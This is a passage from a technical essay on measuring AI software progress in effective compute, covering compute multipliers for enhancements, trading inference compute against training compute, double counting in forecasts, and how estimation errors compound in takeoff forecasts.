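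Estimates are also unreliable when the slope is based on very few models. An agent called LATS, which explores several courses of action before choosing one, scored 71 on a question-answering test where a simpler agent scored 32. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points with roughly ten times the compute. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 39-point gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4 had led by 12 points, the estimate would have been about 1,800.

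For many agents, there is no slope to use for the conversion. A language model by itself can only produce text, but Davidson and colleagues describe one that could run chemistry experiments once researchers connected it to a web browser and laboratory robots. No larger training run would let the bare model do the same, so their survey gives no multiplier for many such techniques. They suggest comparing one agent design with another, which would at least give a defined number, but there was little data for doing so.

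A forecaster cannot add "undefined" to a sum of orders of magnitude. Leaving the enhancement out counts it as zero, and entering the largest number a fitted line produces is arbitrary. It is better to state separately that models have gained the ability and when they gained it.

### Enhancements that weak models cannot use

Many post-training techniques need a capable model. Adding solved examples to the prompt did little for the smaller versions of GPT-3, and small versions of Toolformer had difficulty learning to use their tools. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more. The multiplier for such a technique depends on scale, as the Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM does, and could be 1 or lower at the model size where a researcher first tries it.

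As with the LSTM and the Transformer, the multiplier then also depends on which model's compute the analyst holds fixed. Davidson and colleagues ask how much more compute the original model would need to match the enhanced one. Asking how much less compute the enhanced model would need to match the original can give a different answer, so a forecaster should not multiply one kind of estimate by the other.

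### Gains that cost compute at every use

Training compute is used once, while inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model, is needed for every answer. Several of the largest multipliers come from techniques that greatly increase inference compute. In one such technique, a model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model of the same size rates each of them, so an answer takes about 200 times as much compute.

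A smaller model takes less computation to run, which offsets part of this extra computation. Each token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters (the rule in the first section), so a model with a twentieth of the parameters can produce 20 times as many tokens for the same computation. The next table compares the computation per answer using the technique with the computation per answer for the larger model whose score the technique matched or beat. The last column follows from the ratio of model sizes.

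| Technique | Training multiplier | Cost of an answer, relative to the same model without the technique | Cost of an answer, relative to the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer against GPT-3 | over 20 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Chain of thought, PaLM 62B against 540B | about 9 | up to 10 | up to 1.1 |
| Rating 100 solutions, GPT-3 6B against 175B | over 26 | 200 | about 8 |
| AlphaCode, a million samples against a thousand | over 100 | 1,000 | about 33 |

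Toolformer takes less compute than GPT-3 both to train and to run. Chain of thought uses about as much compute per answer as the larger PaLM model, so it saves training compute with almost no increase in inference compute. The other two techniques save training compute by using more inference compute, and a single multiplier doesn't show that increase.

AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, shows how inference compute can substitute for training compute. It writes many candidate programs, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits ten of the rest. A version with about 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidates per problem did better than a version with about 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand, even though the larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train.

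Whether the small model is more efficient depends on how many problems it solves. Training it instead of the large one saves about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. If each sample is 500 tokens long, the small model uses about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP more on each problem, so the extra inference cancels the training savings after roughly 235,000 problems. Using the small model with a million samples therefore takes less total compute for someone with a handful of hard problems, but more for a company serving the public, which would soon pass that number.

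The exchange also depends on being able to recognize a good answer. AlphaCode uses example tests to eliminate most of its candidate programs, but without a way to check essays, generating a million of them would be little more useful than generating ten.

### Enhancements that unlock the same ability

Post-training techniques probably overlap at least as much as changes to pretraining do, so multiplying their individual multipliers together is likely to overstate the combined gain. A model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in steps gains less from a prompt that asks it to do so. Majority voting and a rating model both choose among many solutions, so using one leaves fewer mistakes for the other to correct.

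AlphaCode shows that multiplying the gains of individual techniques can greatly overstate their combined gain. Its developers added six techniques, one after another, to a version with a billion parameters, which raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the additions lowered the share, from 6.7% to 6.6%, from 7.7% to 6.8% and from 12.4% to 12.2%. A version with 300 million parameters and all six techniques beat the billion-parameter version with none, which gives a combined multiplier of about 6. A forecaster who assumed a typical gain of 5 for each technique would have estimated 5⁶, or more than 15,000.

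Minerva's results are less consistent. Adding majority voting to the further training raised the estimated multiplier from 5 to 6 on GSM8K, but from 5 to 12 on another set of science and mathematics questions. On MATH, majority voting raised the estimate 700-fold, but this figure comes from the same straight-line fit that produces implausible results elsewhere.

The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT is the product of two gains. Training on demonstrations improved the ratings by more than a 30-fold increase in compute did, and training on human preferences then improved them by more than a further 130-fold increase. Multiplying the gains is legitimate in principle because the second builds on the first. But the largest model in the comparison was only about 130 times the size of the smallest, so nobody has seen how raters would judge a model with 3,900 times the compute and neither kind of training.

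Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several techniques are applied to the same task, partly because multiplying the techniques' multipliers together would quickly produce enormous numbers. They could not measure the effect because they found too few studies that tested techniques both separately and together.

### Keeping training and inference apart

The alternative is to report two quantities. Training efficiency is how much less training compute a given score requires when the computation per answer stays the same. Inference efficiency is how much less computation per answer the same score requires when training compute stays the same. Capability then depends on two inputs, and over a limited range one might describe it as:

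score = a + k ln C + h ln c

Here C is training compute and c is the compute spent on each answer. Multiplying c by x adds h ln x to the score. Getting the same gain from training would require multiplying C by x^(h/k). The exponent r = h/k is the exchange rate between the two. In the Hex experiments that Aschenbrenner cites, 1.2 OOMs of compute during play replaced 1 OOM of training compute, so r was about 0.8. In the AlphaCode comparison, 33 times the compute per problem replaced 100 times the training compute, so r was about 1.3.

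The formula also shows how a developer would divide a budget. Over a model's lifetime, Q answers cost Qc in addition to C. The cheapest way to reach a given score is to choose C and c so that:

Qc = rC

If r is 1, the developer should use as much compute for answering questions as for training. If the number of answers then grows tenfold, the developer should use 3.2 times as much compute for training and 3.2 times less for each answer. A model that looks inefficient because its training used so much compute may therefore need the least total compute for a service with many users.

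The exchange rate is unlikely to stay constant. It differs between tasks, and it must fall toward zero once further samples or longer reasoning stop improving the answer. Better post-training can raise it by teaching a model to use a long chain of reasoning well. On this view, o3 outperforms GPT-4o partly because it gains more from each extra token, which fits METR's suggestion that models differ in how well they use additional output. A single score for each model mixes the quality of its training with the amount of reasoning its developer allowed.

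Which quantity matters depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Inference costs matter little when forecasting whether anyone could use a model to do something dangerous even once, because a single user's costs are tiny next to those of pretraining. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing models for dangerous abilities with the best enhancements available, and leaving a safety margin for enhancements not yet invented. The cost of each answer matters a great deal, however, when forecasting how many workers AI could replace.

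Davidson and colleagues point out that a regulator who enforces a limit on training compute by monitoring large runs would miss enhancements that sometimes cost less than 0.01% of the original run. Such a regulator would also rank the small AlphaCode model a hundred times below the large one in training compute, even though the small model solved more problems when it generated a million samples.

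## Counting the same gain twice

Three well-known estimates of software progress seem to agree. Ho and colleagues found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8 months. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), guesses that the gain is about 4 times a year, or a halving every 6 months. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), use the falling cost of running models to estimate a gain of about 3 times a year, or a halving every 7.5 months.

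In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that this agreement means little because the figures measure different things. Ho's is about training compute, Amodei's seems to be about the cost of training, and Gundlach's is about the cost of getting answers from a finished model. A forecaster who multiplies one of these figures by the growth in training compute, without checking what that figure includes, may double-count cheaper chips, better data or a larger training run.

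### Chip utilization and number precision

Chips rarely run at full speed during training, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilization is the share of their maximum speed that a training run achieves. Byrnes imagines that Anthropic has 60% utilization and then buys more chips. The connections between the chips become a bottleneck, and utilization drops to 40%. Engineers rewrite the software and bring utilization back to 60%, which they could fairly call a 1.5-fold gain.

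Suppose the cluster grew from 10,000 chips to 20,000. At 60% utilization, it used to do the work of 6,000 chips at full speed and now does the work of 12,000, so training compute has doubled. A forecaster who multiplies this doubling by 1.5 for better software gets a threefold increase, which counts the software gain twice. The software only restored utilization to 60% after it had fallen to 40%, so a calculation that includes the 1.5 must also include the fall: 2 × (40/60) × 1.5 = 2.

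This kind of repair is probably common. A commenter on Byrnes's post lists utilization of 30% for Megatron-LM on a single chip in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022, and 39% for Llama 4 on 32,000 chips in 2025, and the highest figure on the list is 55%. Engineers have worked hard to keep utilization roughly steady as clusters grew. Even a lasting increase in utilization needs no separate term if the forecaster calculates training compute from C ≈ 6ND, because that formula already counts the operations the chips performed.

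Lower precision causes a similar problem. Many new chips calculate faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Suppose a new chip is twice as fast as the old one at 16 bits, and twice as fast again at 8 bits. Engineers get 8-bit training to work without much loss of quality and record an algorithmic gain of 2. If the forecaster has rated the chip by its 8-bit speed, the hardware term is already 4, so the total comes to 8, even though the company performs only 4 times as many operations per second.

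Another commenter thinks hardware and optimization are very hard to separate, since using a new chip's features is itself an optimization. For the total, it doesn't matter which term includes a gain, as long as only one does. Gains from higher utilization and lower precision also have limits. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so a developer at 39% can gain at most a factor of 2.6, and a number needs at least one bit. A forecast therefore shouldn't treat either gain as a yearly rate that continues indefinitely.

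### Distillation without the teacher

Researchers who distill a large "teacher" model into a smaller "student" usually report only the student's training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and took about 3% as much compute to train. Counting only the student's compute gives an apparent compute multiplier of 33, but DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and training both takes about 103% of the compute needed to train BERT alone.

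The saving depends on how many students share a teacher. If the teacher costs T, each student costs S, and ordinary training would cost about T per model, the multiplier for n students is:

m = nT/(T + nS)

With S at 3% of T, the multiplier is 0.97 for one student, 7.7 for ten and 25 for a hundred. The formula still slightly overstates the multiplier, because it leaves out the compute the teacher uses to process the student's training text. A teacher with ten times the student's parameters uses about 20 operations per student parameter to process each token (2 per teacher parameter), compared with 6 for training the student.

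The abstract of *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) gives the saving both per model and for the whole family. Cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters to make versions with 8 and 4 billion took up to 40 times fewer training tokens per model than training them from scratch. For all three models together, the saving in compute was only 1.8 times, because the largest still had to be trained in full. If every model would otherwise train on the same amount of text, the arithmetic is (15 + 8 + 4)/(15 + 12/40), or about 1.8.

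In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested when distillation is worthwhile, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute, if a teacher already existed or would have other uses. Ordinary training was better if the teacher had to be trained for just one student.

Distillation can inflate an effective-compute total if the teacher is counted as compute growth and the student as software progress. Suppose last year's best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. This year, the developer trains a teacher with 10²⁶ FLOP using the same methods, then distills it into a student that matches last year's best model for 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest run has grown tenfold, and the compute needed for last year's capability has fallen tenfold. Multiplying the two gives a hundredfold gain, but the teacher's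 effective compute is only 10 times that of last year's best model, and the student's is the same as that model's.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

Many papers count better data as algorithmic progress, so a forecaster who takes the term to mean only algorithms may add a separate factor for data and count it twice. If a threefold gain already includes a factor of 1.5 from better data, multiplying by 1.5 again gives 4.5 instead of 3.

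The mistake could be large if Beren Millidge is right about how much data matter. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge proposes that forecasters use separate terms for compute, algorithms and data, and says that few truly algorithmic improvements have had a massive impact in recent years. The main exception is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which itself depends on good data. Millidge's example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that does far better than Meta's Llama 2 with nearly the same architecture and training setup. Developers also pay a great deal for data, and Epoch AI notes that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

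Millidge suggested training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, and expected data to account for most of the gain. Patel and Han later ran a small version of this test. Six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

Millidge's claim is mostly about benchmarks. Millidge uses "high-quality data" to mean text suited to the tasks that people care about and test. Such text can raise benchmark scores a great deal while doing little to reduce the loss on a fixed collection of unrelated text. Because Ho and colleagues measured loss, Byrnes doubts that better data explain much of the rate of progress they found. For the same models, data could explain most of the progress on a mathematics benchmark but little of the progress in loss.

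The line between data and algorithms is also unclear when AI systems produce the data. One of Byrnes's commenters mentions AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its training data came entirely from its algorithm, so crediting the data would be odd. Likewise, collections of problems for reinforcement learning were of little use until researchers had a method for learning from them. A forecaster can avoid the question by using one rate for the complete recipe and no separate term for data.

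### Post-training counted in two places

Anson Ho's guess of 10 times a year covers all training, including post-training. If a forecaster multiplies it by Anthropic's informal figure of 3 times a year for post-training, they count post-training twice and get 30 times a year. After two years, their forecast is 9 times too high.

The overlap is only partial for rates based on benchmark scores. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 6 times a year, already includes some post-training gains. Multiplying it by 3 for post-training would count those gains twice, but leaving out the 3 would miss any that the estimate did not capture. If the figure of 3 is right, the combined rate is between 6 and 18 times a year. A forecaster can avoid the overlap by multiplying the rate for pretraining loss, 2.7, by 3 to get 8.1.

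### What Amodei's 4x includes

Amodei describes three processes that drive AI progress. Larger training runs give better results. New ideas "shift the curve", so that the same result costs less. Companies also occasionally start to scale up something new, as they did with reinforcement learning in 2024. His estimate of 4 times a year is for shifts in the curve, and he discusses reinforcement learning separately.

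He calls an idea a 2x compute multiplier if it lets a developer score 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He says every leading company regularly finds multipliers, often about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x and occasionally about 10x.

He measures in money rather than operations. He counts running a model more efficiently on its hardware among the things that shift the curve, and adds that new generations of hardware have "the same effect". For the yearly rate, he starts from the figure of 1.68 in his team's 2020 paper, by Hernandez and Brown. He notes that progress has probably sped up since, and that the figure leaves out efficiency and hardware. He then guesses 4, which he later calls the trend in the "cost curve decrease".

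Amodei's figure of 4 seems to include gains from cheaper hardware. If so, it should not be multiplied by the growth in training compute, because cheaper chips are one reason developers can afford more operations. Hernandez and Brown treated hardware and algorithmic gains separately, and wrote that they multiply. If performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, removing that gain from Amodei's figure leaves 4/1.3, or about 3.1.

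Byrnes finds even the original figure hard to believe. Amodei has worked on language models for at least seven years, and 4⁷ is about 16,000. Byrnes allows that progress may once have been slower, but thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000. He can account for only part of that:

- Core learning algorithms, such as mixture-of-experts designs and better optimizers, have given perhaps 10 times since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself.
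- Methods for handling long texts are important, but Byrnes doesn't know how to measure them. He is skeptical that they are worth more than 100 times.
- Optimizations for particular hardware might give 20 times over a careless first version, and perhaps 3 times over one that engineers have already improved for some months.
- Better data may also be included, though Amodei's wording does not suggest it.

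Byrnes therefore suspects that much of the remainder is double counting. The examples of restored utilization and lower precision are his.

One commenter objected that Amodei was guessing the current rate, not the average over seven years, which makes a large difference to the total. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68-fold to 4-fold a year, it averaged about 2.6-fold, and the total gain over seven years was about 790-fold. If the final rate is only 3.1-fold after excluding hardware, the total is about 310-fold. A 10-fold gain from core algorithms would then leave a 31-fold gain for data, long texts and optimization combined, which is quite plausible.

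Byrnes replied that he would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when more easy improvements were left to find. He also pointed out that three of Amodei's 10x multipliers would make 1,000x. Amodei does not say how many such multipliers there have been, though, and separately measured gains may overlap. The essay shows that his 4x is the wrong number to multiply by growth in FLOP, but it is too brief to establish that Amodei himself counted any gain twice.

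### The rebuttal from open models

The commenter who listed the utilization figures also argued that Byrnes had greatly underestimated the gains from core algorithms. Byrnes relied on experiments by Gundlach's team that covered about six changes, but the commenter counts more than 40 that the field has produced. The list comes from the published methods of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. It includes finer-grained mixtures of experts, a more compact form of attention, training to predict several future tokens at once, and the optimizer Muon, which the commenter estimates gives a gain of about 2 times by itself.

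The list shows that the experiments were incomplete, and Hans Gundlach agrees. He replied that his team deliberately left out Muon, reinforcement learning and the newer methods for long texts because it was trying to account for progress up to 2023. But the total gain depends on the size of each improvement, since forty improvements of 2% would multiply to a factor of 2.2, and forty of 10% to a factor of 45. Several of the listed techniques save memory, keep training stable or belong to post-training, so they may not affect pretraining efficiency. The value for Muon also looks high, since controlled tests by Wen and colleagues found gains of 1.1 to 1.4 times for the best new optimizers.

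The commenter also cites scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of two open model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with about a tenth of the compute. None of the three used distillation, and Gopher even used the less efficient Kaplan split between parameters and text. The commenter concludes that DeepMind had better methods that are not obvious from its paper.

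Byrnes offers another explanation, that better data could account for the tenfold gain. Gopher's training collection contained a lot of news and 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the other two models' collection. The older model is also the more efficient one, so the comparison is poor evidence of algorithmic progress over time. The gain may reflect a lasting difference between laboratories.

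The commenter's evidence justifies a wider range for core algorithms than Byrnes's wording suggests, but it does not support a particular higher number. Byrnes's estimate is also uncertain. He first put it at 3 to 5, also excluding the Chinchilla correction, and raised it to 10 after readers commented on the first version. The utilization figures support his case because they show how much optimization work produces no lasting gain in efficiency.

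### Where nanochat's savings came from

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* describes how, in January 2026, his small open-source project nanochat passed GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 benchmarks. The training run took about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost $73. The cost fell almost 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to the figure Simon Willison (2026) quotes.

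Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but does not say how much each contributed. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Where it belongs in an effective-compute total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | price of compute |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | compute multiplier |
| Optimization for the hardware | 2.5 | training compute, through higher utilization |
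| Better data | 8 | compute multiplier |
| Product | 600 | |

Only algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed. Together they give a 40-fold gain, or 1.7-fold a year. A forecaster who treated the full 2.5-fold a year as software progress would project a 39-fold gain over four years instead of 8-fold. The forecaster would also count hardware and utilization gains twice, because the growth of training compute already includes them.

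The total is a real measurement, but the four factors are Byrnes's guesses, chosen to fit it. He based the hardware factor on the general trend of 30% a year (1.3⁷ is about 6), not on the two chips. Karpathy's figures allow a rough check. GPT-2 took 5,376 TPU v3 chip-hours at $8 each, and nanochat took about 24 H100 chip-hours at $3 each. The lower price per chip-hour accounts for a factor of about 2.7, so for the hardware factor to be 6, an H100 would have to be only 2.25 times as fast as a TPU v3. Its rated speed is several times higher than that, so the hardware factor is probably too low and some of the others too high. If hardware contributed 12, the remaining factors would have to multiply to 50 instead of 100.

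The optimization factor may well be too high. One commenter points out that TPUs are known for high utilization, which would have left less to gain. The data factor depends heavily on the test. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, whose educational pages suit CORE's tests of reasoning and knowledge.

### Falling prices for running models

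Gundlach and colleagues measured how quickly the price of a given benchmark score falls. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted this formula:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ ln(Y/(1 − Y)) + β₂t

Y is the model's score as a fraction, and t is time in years. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The main fits use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

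| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |
| Open-weight models | 4.6 times | 4.7 times |
| Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2 times (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3 times (1.4 to 7.9) |

Any company can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Closed models' prices may also fall because their developers accept smaller profits. Those smaller profits could explain much of the difference between 11.7 and 4.7 on AIME.

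The final figure of about 3 depends on several choices. When every open-weight model is included, not just the best value ones, the hardware-adjusted rate on GPQA Diamond is 0.85, which means no progress. The hardware adjustment assumes that costs fall by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. But the cited source reports that performance per dollar rises by 30%, a factor of 1.3, which would leave 3.5 instead of 3.2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also gives an estimate of 3.2, but it takes the number from this study, so it is not independent confirmation.

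Even a perfect estimate would not be a training multiplier, because developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, for example by training a small model on far more text than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Recording the resulting price cut as a tenfold gain in training efficiency would count an increase in training compute as a saving.

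Distillation also lowers prices, and Byrnes thinks it explains most of the threefold yearly fall. One commenter replied that distillation should give a single large gain, after which small models improve only as fast as the large ones they learn from. Byrnes answered that this is enough to keep prices falling, and the commenter largely agreed. For example, if a developer distilled last year's best model into one with 100 billion parameters, a better teacher this year might produce an equally good student with 40 billion, which needs 40% as much compute per token. If the teacher improved because its training run was larger, the price cut is a result of compute growth, and multiplying the two gains together would count that growth twice.

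Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model on a benchmark grew by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, controlling for price roughly halved the measured yearly improvement among the best-value models. Some of the apparent software progress on that test therefore came from spending more on each answer.

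### Auditing a stack

The next table applies these points to an invented forecast for one year.

| Entry | Claimed gain | Corrected gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, in operations | 4 | 4 | |
| Higher chip utilization | 1.5 | 1 | already in the count of operations |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | 1.3 | 1 | already in the count of operations |
| "Algorithms", from comparing the loss of complete pretraining recipes | 3 | 3 | |
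| Better data | 1.5 | 1 | the recipes already included the data |
| Post-training | 3 | 3 | pretraining loss does not include it |
| Product | 105 | 36 | |

A reader can check any such forecast in the same way:

1. Write down the unit of every entry. A gain in dollars includes cheaper hardware, so remove the hardware trend before multiplying by growth in operations.
2. Find out how the forecaster estimated training compute. If the estimate counts operations performed, delete separate entries for utilization and precision. If it comes from the number of chips and their rated speed, check which utilization and precision it assumes.
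3. For every yearly rate, list what differed between the older and newer models: architecture, data, post-training, length of reasoning. Delete any separate entry for something on the list.
4. Look for distilled models. Add a share of the teacher's compute, or leave these models out if the forecast is about the frontier.
5. Keep inference prices out of the training total.
6. Trace each number to the original measurement, since two papers may be repeating the same one.
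7. Ask whether each gain can recur. A repair to utilization or a switch to 8-bit numbers is not a yearly rate.
8. Compare the product with a direct comparison of the oldest and newest complete recipes, if anyone has made one. If the product is larger, some entries overlap or interact.

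## From the total to a forecast: how the errors grow

Forecasters compound yearly rates, which also compounds the errors in those rates. Suppose training compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, adding 2 OOMs in four years. Anson Ho's best guess for software progress, in his article for Epoch AI, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

| Software progress, per year | Software, four years | Software and compute, four years | As a factor | Time to gain 6 OOMs |
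|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 OOMs | 3.2 OOMs | 1,600 | 7.5 years |
| 10 times | 4.0 OOMs | 6.0 OOMs | 1 million | 4.0 years |
| 50 times | 6.8 OOMs | 8.8 OOMs | 625 million | 2.7 years |

The lowest and highest rates differ by a factor of 25, so after four years the totals differ by 25⁴, or about 390,000.

### Why the errors do not average out

Good and bad years partly cancel out when the variation is random. If each year's progress varies independently by e OOMs around a known average, the typical error after n years is e√n. But Ho's range describes uncertainty about the average itself. If the true average is 2 times a year and the forecaster assumes 10, the forecast overestimates each year's progress by 0.7 OOMs. A constant yearly error of e OOMs adds up to e × n after n years. Over four years, independent errors of 0.7 OOMs would typically add up to about 1.4 OOMs, while a constant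 error of that size adds up to 2.8.

Uncertainty about compute growth adds little to the total if it is independent of uncertainty about software. If compute growth is uncertain by 0.2 OOMs a year and software by 0.7, the combined uncertainty is √(0.2² + 0.7²), or 0.73. If the two errors always go in the same direction, the combined uncertainty is 0.9. The errors go in the same direction when software gains depend on scale, because slower compute growth then also slows software progress.

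An error in the estimated effect of compute on benchmark scores does cancel in a forecast of those scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a model's score rises by k for each unit of ln C, where C is training compute. Suppose the best models gain 0.55 units a year while their compute grows fivefold, and the forecaster attributes the rest of the gain to software. Software then multiplies effective compute by e^(0.55/k − ln 5) each year, which is 3.1 if k is 0.20 and 20 if k is 0.12. But the forecaster converts effective compute back into a score by multiplying its logarithm by the same k, which gives 0.55 units a year in both cases.

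The forecast of the score is therefore much more reliable than the multiplier if both trends continue, but in that case the forecaster could have extended the score directly, without effective compute. Effective compute becomes useful when one of the trends changes, but then the errors stop canceling. If compute grows by half as many OOMs a year, the forecast is 0.39 units a year with a k of 0.20 and 0.45 with a k of 0.12.

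### If compute growth halves

If compute growth halves in the first example, compute adds 1 OOM over four years instead of 2 OOMs. Software progress falls from s OOMs a year to s(1 − φ/2), where φ is the share of that progress, measured in OOMs, that depends on scale. The last column of the table uses a φ of 0.88, the share that Gundlach and colleagues found by extrapolating from LSTMs and Transformers.

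| Software progress at the old rate of compute growth | Four-year total, compute growth unchanged | Compute growth halved, independent gains | Compute growth halved, scale-dependent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | 3.2 OOMs | 2.2 OOMs | 1.7 OOMs |
| 10 times a year | 6.0 OOMs | 5.0 OOMs | 3.2 OOMs |
| 50 times a year | 8.8 OOMs | 7.8 OOMs | 4.8 OOMs |

With independent gains, the slowdown lowers the total by 1 OOM, whatever the rate of software progress. With scale-dependent gains, it lowers the total by 1.5 OOMs in the first row and 4.0 in the last, so a forecaster who believes in fast software progress has more reason to find out how much of it depends on scale. In the middle row, wrongly assuming independence makes the total about 58 times too high.

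A φ of 0.88 is probably too high for software progress as a whole, because the experiments behind it covered neither post-training nor new data. Ho points out that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explain this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Data might keep improving if compute growth slowed, although the benefit of better data could also depend on scale.

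### From effective compute to ability

A total in OOMs doesn't measure what a model can do, so a forecast needs a second conversion, from effective compute to capability. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt attempts this for AI systems that already match top human experts. He calls the post more speculative than his usual writing.

Greenblatt starts from the point at which AI can do all of an AI company's research. His median estimate is that software would then add about 6 OOMs of effective compute in the first year, the equivalent of five years of overall progress at about 15 times a year. The company could use the gain to run more copies, to run them faster or to make them more intelligent. He guesses that each OOM could provide all of the following at once:

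- 3 times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- a 20-fold improvement in rank within a profession (going from 1,000th best to 50th, for example)

Over 6 OOMs, these gains compound to roughly 1,000 times as many copies, 4 times the speed and an 8-OOM improvement in rank. Greenblatt assumes that the company starts with the equivalent of 20,000 copies, each working 50 times as fast as a person and about as good as the tenth-best AI researcher. The company would end the year with about 20 million copies, each working 200 times as fast as a person.

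Rank is easy to picture, but Greenblatt thinks it understates progress beyond the human range, so he prefers to measure quality in standard deviations (SDs) of ability within a profession. He estimates that each OOM adds about 1.2 SDs. In a profession of 2 million people, someone 2 SDs above the median ranks about 50,000th, compared with about 2,700th at 3 SDs and about 63rd at 4 SDs.

Rank and SDs give very different results far above the human range. In fields other than AI research, Greenblatt's systems start out roughly as good as the 100th best person. Measured by rank, 6 OOMs make them as good as the best person on a million Earths. Measured by SDs, they end about 11 SDs above the median, and if ability followed a normal distribution that far, it would take more than 10²¹ Earths to find such a person. Greenblatt notes that human variation would not extend nearly that far, so the figure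 mainly shows how much the result depends on the choice of scale.

The estimate of 1.2 SDs comes from a few rough comparisons:

| Comparison | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams that people take | about 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3, on competitive programming and mathematics | about 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero during training, compared with human Go players | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 6 |

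The first comparison also shows how imprecise these conversions are. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SDs on the SAT and by 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, and Greenblatt puts the difference in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 OOMs. The gain per OOM is therefore anywhere from 0.3 to 1.4 SDs. The difference in effective compute is itself an estimate, and a forecaster whose methods overstate effective compute will understate the gain per OOM. These two errors partly cancel if the total and the conversion come from the same forecaster, but not if they come from different ones.

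If each OOM adds 1 to 4 SDs of ability, the four-year totals of 3.2 to 8.8 OOMs become 3 to 35 SDs. Greenblatt adds that an extra 6 SDs might be worth much less in some fields than in others. The best AI researchers seem to achieve far more than the median one, which suggests that returns do not diminish immediately above the human range, but nobody has data from beyond that range.

### What forecasting models do with the rate

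Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can be very sensitive to the assumed rate of software progress. Ho gives the example of Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates how much compute such a system would need and when that compute will become affordable. The model's original median was around 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. Cotra had lowered the rate partly because developers can tune their models to benchmarks. That correction was reasonable, but it seems to have made the forecast worse.

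More recent models, such as the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, also include a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the project's takeoff forecast follows a growth model by the economist Charles Jones, which measures all research effort in a single unit. The project's later AI Futures Model also uses effective compute as a central quantity. As effective compute rises, AI can do more of the research, which raises effective compute further.

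Feedback can also lead forecasters to count the same gain twice. In *AI 2027*, AI has already sped up research substantially by the time it can do all the coding. Greenblatt warns that a forecaster who extends recent progress has to correct for any such speedup. Suppose progress last year was three times as fast as human researchers alone would have managed, and full automation would make it five times as fast as that human-only pace. A forecaster who multiplies last year's pace by five would predict 15 times the human-only pace instead of five, because they counted the threefold speedup twice.

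Whether the feedback can sustain itself depends on the returns to research, usually written r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is below 1, the feedback dies out. If r is above 1, each round of research produces more than enough extra automated labor for the next round, and progress accelerates even without more computing hardware. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

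They estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, so the uncertain yearly multiplier m goes straight into the answer:

r = ln m / ln(growth factor of research effort)

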